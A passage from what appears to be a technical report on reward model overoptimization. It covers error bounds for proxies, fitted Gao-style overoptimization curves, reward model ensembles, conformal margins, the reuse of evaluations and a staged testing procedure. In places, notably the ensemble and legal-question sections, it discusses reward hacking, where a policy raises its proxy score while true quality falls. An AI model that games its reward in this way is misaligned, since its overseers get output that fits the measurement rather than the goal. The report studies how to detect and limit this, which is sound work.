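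Worst-case reasoning can also improve the proxy instead of restricting the policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) does this for learned simulators. Its method looks for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, collects real data where the simulator's errors matter most, and retrains the simulator. The paper shows that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can find this policy if its reward is an estimate of the simulator's error at each step. In continuous control tasks, the method cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best real performance.

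This approach gives up less value because the designer can optimize harder once the simulator is more accurate. But it requires real data from the situations where the simulator is most wrong. A robotics lab can often collect these data safely, while a hospital might have to give patients treatments whose effects it cannot predict.

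## Estimating the error and setting the threshold in practice

Every rule in this report has a setting whose right value depends on facts about the proxy that the designer has to estimate. The table lists those facts and the data that could help estimate them. A *label* here is a measurement of the true objective, such as an expert's judgment of a response.

| Rule | Setting | What it depends on | Possible data |
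|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound | Margin | Sampling error on each option | Numbers of trials, known propensities |
| Quantilizer | q | Average absolute error under the reference distribution | Labelled reference samples and a cap on the error |
| Chi-squared penalty | β | Mean squared error, and the coverage coefficient of a comparison policy | The same, plus probability ratios |
| KL penalty | β | Average of e^(error/β) under the reference distribution | The same, but in practice labelled outputs at several values of β |
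| Best-of-N | N | True reward at each percentile of the proxy | Labelled responses from the whole ranking, as in HedgeTune |
| Early stopping | Angle θ | Error on all states and actions, even unvisited ones | No ordinary sample is enough |
| Termination in Bayesian optimization | Tolerance | Error in the measurements | Repeated measurements, such as cross-validation |
| Bayesian averaging | Prior | Spread of true values | Results on similar past problems |

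Random labels measure typical errors well, but they are a poor way to rule out the rare, large errors that an optimizer finds.

### What it takes to rule out rare errors

If a fraction p of reference responses are failures, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer who finds no failures in 3,000 labelled responses can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

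A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make a response 100 times as likely, so its failure rate could be as high as 10%. Only about 30 of the 3,000 responses rank in the top 1%, and the other 2,970 don't directly show what the quantilizer produces. Finding no failures among 30 responses also gives a bound of about 10%, so the first bound is less crude than it looks.

It is much more efficient to label the quantilizer's own output:

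| Labels, with no failures found | Source of the responses | Bound on the quantilizer's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Reference policy | 10% |
| 30 | Quantilizer | 10% |
| 300,000 | Reference policy | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | Quantilizer | 0.1% |

The developer still has to generate and score about 100 responses for each one an expert labels, but this usually takes far fewer resources than the labelling.

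Reference labels also give a bound that holds for any ranking, so the developer can retrain the reward model without collecting new labels. Labels on optimized output apply only to the policy that produced it. A hospital can also collect reference labels from ordinary care, without trying a new policy on patients.

To bound the average error, the designer also needs a cap on how large an error can be. Suppose no error can exceed 10, and the proxy scores 3,000 random options exactly right. Then, with 95% confidence, it scores at most 0.1% of options wrongly, so the average absolute error is at most 0.1% of 10, or 0.01. The running example assumes this bound, and the best quantilizer there guarantees 0.86. If errors could reach 1,000, the same bound would require 300,000 labels, and with no cap, no number of labels would be enough.

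The mean squared error is harder to bound. With a cap of 10, the squared error can reach 100, so the same 3,000 labels limit its mean only to 0.1% of 100, or 0.1. For a comparison policy with a coverage coefficient of 10, the chi-squared penalty's regret bound of 2√(Cε) is then 2, which is useless when values lie between 0 and 1. Establishing the root mean square error of 0.05 used in the previous section would take about 120,000 labels.

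### Fitted overoptimization curves

Because direct bounds need so many labels, researchers have looked for regular patterns that would let a developer measure true reward at low optimization pressure and extrapolate to higher pressure. The best-known curves come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, as the true objective. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. After optimizing against a proxy, they could score as many responses as they liked with the gold model.

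Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold reward was approximately

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The turning point is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-N, this means α − 2βd = 0, so

d = α/(2β), with a peak gain of α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, it means α − β ln d − β = 0, so

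d = e^(α/β − 1), with a peak gain of βd

(A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and N is about 147 samples. The curve returns to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million samples.

The turning point for reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the fit. If α/β is 3, true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 55, but an estimate of α/β that is 10% too low or too high puts the estimated peak at 30 or 99. The curve is quite flat near its top, so stopping at either of these points would lose only 4% to 6% of the peak gain.

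Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using at most 1,000 samples per prompt, then found that it predicted results well for up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing the full curves, so its fit is weaker evidence. That formula also cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

A KL budget does not carry over between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy for the same gain. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result for the penalty may depend on their training settings.

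The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment. The paper lists the responses that best-of-N chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top-scoring response was "A sponge" with 10 samples, an answer about a tornado with 100, and an answer about a pothole with 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge. The example also shows that a smooth average curve can hide erratic results on individual prompts.

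### Do the curves predict new runs?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. When GPT-4's preferences were used in place of gold reward, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. This suggests the formula's shape is fairly general, but a good fit to finished runs does not show that a developer could have located the peak in advance.

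Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak depends on the number M of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their theoretical model, the possible gain grows with the square root of ln M, and the KL budget should grow in proportion to ln M. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is about ln N − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many samples.

They tested the prediction about the peak with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. √(ln M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, but for the smallest proxy they could not tell from the data whether √(ln M) or ln M fitted better. They have not yet tested the result with human labels or trained policies.

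A more direct approach is to forecast the curve from human ratings before optimizing. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive an approximation for the KL solution at low pressure:

true gain ≈ A √KL + B × KL

This has the same form as the best-of-N curve, with B in place of −β. The constant A is √2 times the covariance between proxy and true quality, divided by the proxy's standard deviation, and B corrects for curvature. A developer can estimate A and B from items that several people have rated.

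The researchers estimated A and B on 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gain from reweighting the rest towards high proxy scores. The datasets covered summaries, translations and stories. At a KL divergence of 0.10, the average forecast error was 4% to 17% of the average gain. But that is very little optimization pressure, since even best-of-2 has a KL divergence of about 0.19 when there are no ties. Choi and colleagues warn that a negative B indicates slowing gains, not an eventual fall, so a developer shouldn't use the formula to find the peak.

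The forecast was much less accurate for a model trained with DPO. The average gain, measured with a second reward model, was 0.021, about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same KL divergence. The forecast was off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.021 for predicting no gain.

Early results can also be misleading about later ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predicted how changes to a reward model would affect the gap between proxy and gold reward. Their method relies on a small increase in optimization pressure changing the average of any quantity in proportion to its covariance with the reward. They sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, scored them with the old and new reward models, and computed the covariance between the current gap and the change in score.

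The forecasts were fixed before the 54 training runs began. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted ranking of six artificial edits correlated at 0.94 with the actual ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. By then the actual ranking had itself reversed, so a 30-step pilot run would have been just as misleading. For three replacement reward models trained in the ordinary way, the order held until step 200. The policy had only 1.7 billion parameters.

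Some proxies do not produce a peak. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and measured its accuracy on 84 held-out questions. Accuracy was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose and the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. These figures are imprecise because there were so few questions, but over the whole run accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on a set of 320. The reinforcement learning formula always rises at first if β is positive, so it could not have predicted this. Conversely, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy whose error is the same on every response still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-N performance never declines.

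A fitted curve is therefore useful for deciding where to collect labels, but it cannot replace them.

### Reward model ensembles

Developers can also estimate a proxy's error by training several reward models and comparing their scores. Averaging the scores reduces the part of the error that is independent between models. If the shared part has mean square s² and the independent part has variance v, the average of n models has a mean squared error of

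s² + v/n

Suppose a single model has a root mean square error of 0.05, half of its mean squared error is shared with the other models, and the comparison policy has a coverage coefficient of 10. The chi-squared penalty's regret bound is 0.32 with one model and 0.24 with five. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.22. If none of the error were shared, five models would lower the bound to 0.14.

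Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related result for the KL penalty. As the number of models, n, grows, the true reward from optimizing their average approaches the true reward from optimizing the true objective with the same penalty, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They assume that rewards are bounded and that the models are independent draws whose errors average zero on every response. They leave shared biases to future work.

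Shared biases are likely because the models usually learn from the same annotators and often start from the same pretrained network. If annotators tend to prefer long answers, every model in the ensemble will overrate length. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles reduced reward hacking. The title of one of the cited papers, by Eisenstein and others, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it.

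Disagreement between the models is also a poor estimate of the total error. In the example with five models, the root mean square error of their average is 0.016 when estimated from disagreement, but the actual error is 0.039. A developer can discover the difference by labelling some responses. These should include optimized output, since the models may share mistakes on unfamiliar responses.

### Conformal prediction

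*Conformal prediction* turns labelled errors into a margin without assuming anything about how the proxy works. To find a margin that holds for 90% of new responses, the developer does the following:

1. Label n responses that played no part in training the proxy.
2. Compute how much the proxy overrates each one.
3. Sort these errors from lowest to highest, and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
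4. Subtract it from the proxy score of each new response.

With 99 labels, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If this is 1.2 points and the reward model gives a new response 8 points, the lower bound is 6.8.

The guarantee requires the labelled and new responses to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Random draws from one distribution satisfy this. Exchangeability makes the new response's error equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

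Optimization breaks this condition because it selects new responses for their high scores. In the running example, suppose the proxy overrates the top option by 10 and scores the others correctly. A random set of 99 labels will almost always give a margin of zero, which is correct for 999 of the 1,000 options but wrong for the one the optimizer picks.

The loss can be large even at moderate pressure. Suppose a margin holds for 90% of reference responses, and the 10% where it fails all score higher than the rest. Best-of-N then returns one of those 10% whenever the batch contains any, so the margin holds for only 0.9^N of the returned responses, which is 81% for N = 2 and 35% for N = 10.

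*C-GRPO* (2026) proves that, in general, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, apart from a small correction for the number of labels. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at a distance of 0.9 from its reference distribution, so a 90% margin keeps no guaranteed coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a similar bound for a method that stops a solver early. The bound is more useful there because the solver doesn't choose which problems it receives, so the shift may be small.

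Some methods already use conformal intervals in training. According to *Range-GRPO* (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses the width of each response's interval to rescale the training signal, but does not explicitly correct for the changing distribution of responses. *Range-GRPO* corrects for this change by weighting each labelled example by the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

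Weighting restores the guarantee if the ratios are correct, but it adds no information about responses that are missing from the labels. With 1,000 reference labels and a quantilizer at q = 0.01, only about 10 labels have nonzero weight. Ten labels are just enough for a finite 90% margin, but a 95% margin would be infinite. A policy that trains against the corrected margins shifts again, so the developer has to repeat the correction.

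Lower bounds can also be useful without a formal guarantee. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) studied *process reward models*, which score unfinished solutions to math problems. Developers often read these scores as the probability that the language model will reach the right answer, but the researchers found that the scores were often too high, especially on unfamiliar, difficult problems. They had the language model finish each partial solution many times and counted the correct answers. They then retrained the final layer of the reward model to predict several quantiles of the success rate.

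If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For C = 95%, this is 5 attempts if p is 0.5 and 14 if p is 0.2. A developer who trusts a score of 0.5 when the true rate is 0.2 will make 5 attempts and succeed only 67% of the time. Using a low quantile instead of the average guards against this. But the formula assumes that the developer can recognize a correct answer, so it gives a sensible search budget but doesn't limit overoptimization.

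*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) defines a calibrated reward as the percentile of a response's proxy score among the reference policy's responses. Computing this percentile requires no labels, so calibration in this sense does not measure how often the proxy is wrong.

### When the evaluation becomes a second proxy

Reusing labels can make them less useful. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. A held-out evaluation becomes such a proxy when a developer uses it to choose between policies, for example by picking the best checkpoint with a rule like EvalStop.

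The optimizer's curse then applies. If 20 policies each have a true accuracy of 80% and the developer compares them on 500 questions, the highest score will be about 83.3%, assuming independent errors. The bias is smaller for checkpoints from a single run because they tend to get the same questions right.

The problem is worse when results from one check influence the next policy. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 true-or-false questions. A developer who knows nothing about the subject submits random answer sheets and reverses all the answers on any sheet that scores below 50%. Each sheet then scores about 51% on average. A majority vote over 101 sheets scores about 60%, and a vote over 1,001 sheets scores about 79%. Both votes would score 50% on new questions.

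Fresh labels for every check remove this feedback. Retraining the reward model on them can also improve the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that using k successive reward models over the same total distance d would add βd ln k to the gain, so going from one model to two would help as much as going from eight to sixteen. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same.

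If new labels are too expensive, the developer can correct for repeated looks. The correction depends on how the results affect later choices. The table assumes 3,000 test cases, a pass only when there are no failures, and 95% confidence that no accepted policy exceeds the bound:

| Use of the test cases | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| One policy | 0.10% |
| Up to 20 policies in a fixed order, stopping at the first that fails | 0.10% |
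| 20 policies chosen in advance, accepting any that pass | 0.20% |
| 20 policies, each of which may depend on all earlier passes and fails | 0.56% |

Testing in a fixed order needs no correction because a mistake is possible only if the first policy that exceeds the bound passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In the last row, 20 pass-or-fail results can lead to about a million different policies, and the bound has to cover all of them. If the developer sees the exact scores or studies individual failures, there are far more possible policies and the bound is weaker.

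The simplest protection is a final test that the developer uses once. If the policy fails and the developer changes it in response, the next version needs a new test. Even with new tests, the developer has to limit the number of attempts. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy, a developer who tests ten different unsafe policies has about a 40% chance of passing at least one.

### A procedure

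The following steps combine the methods above and are for language model developers who can safely label optimized responses. Each step includes its basis.

1. Define the true objective, what counts as a failure, and the highest acceptable failure rate, say 1%. These are judgments, and no later calculation can correct them.
2. Label random responses from the reference policy. This gives a valid bound on its failure rate, and on the average error if the developer can justify a cap. If the reference policy already fails too often, start from a different one.
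3. Use the bound to choose a cautious initial setting, such as q or N. The guarantee is proved under the rule's assumptions about the error. Without a justified cap or a known correlation, the setting is only a guess.
4. Choose several stronger settings, using fitted curves, ensemble disagreement or a pilot run. This step is heuristic, so the developer should use it only to decide which policies to test.
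5. Fix the list of policies and test them from the most cautious to the least. With a limit of 1%, each policy passes if 300 random responses contain no failures. Stop at the first policy that fails and keep the last one that passed. This limits the chance of accepting an unsafe policy to 5%, provided that the labels are correct and the order does not depend on the test results.
6. Compare the average true reward of the policies that passed. A fall suggests overoptimization even if there were no failures. Choosing the policy with the highest average is reasonable, but its measured average will be somewhat too high.
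7. Test the chosen policy once on 300 new prompts. The result is valid even if the developer departed from the planned order earlier, but only for prompts from the same source.
8. After release, watch for new kinds of prompts and outliers among the responses, and collect new labels when they appear. The alarms are heuristic, since none is certain to detect a new kind of failure.

A policy with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail the test in step 5 about a quarter of the time. Allowing one failure in 474 responses gives the same protection and reduces that to about 8%. For a failure limit of 0.001%, even the version that allows no failures would take 300,000 labels per policy. Testing is rarely practical at that level, so the developer has to rely on an assumption about the worst possible error or on a reference policy whose safety is already well established.
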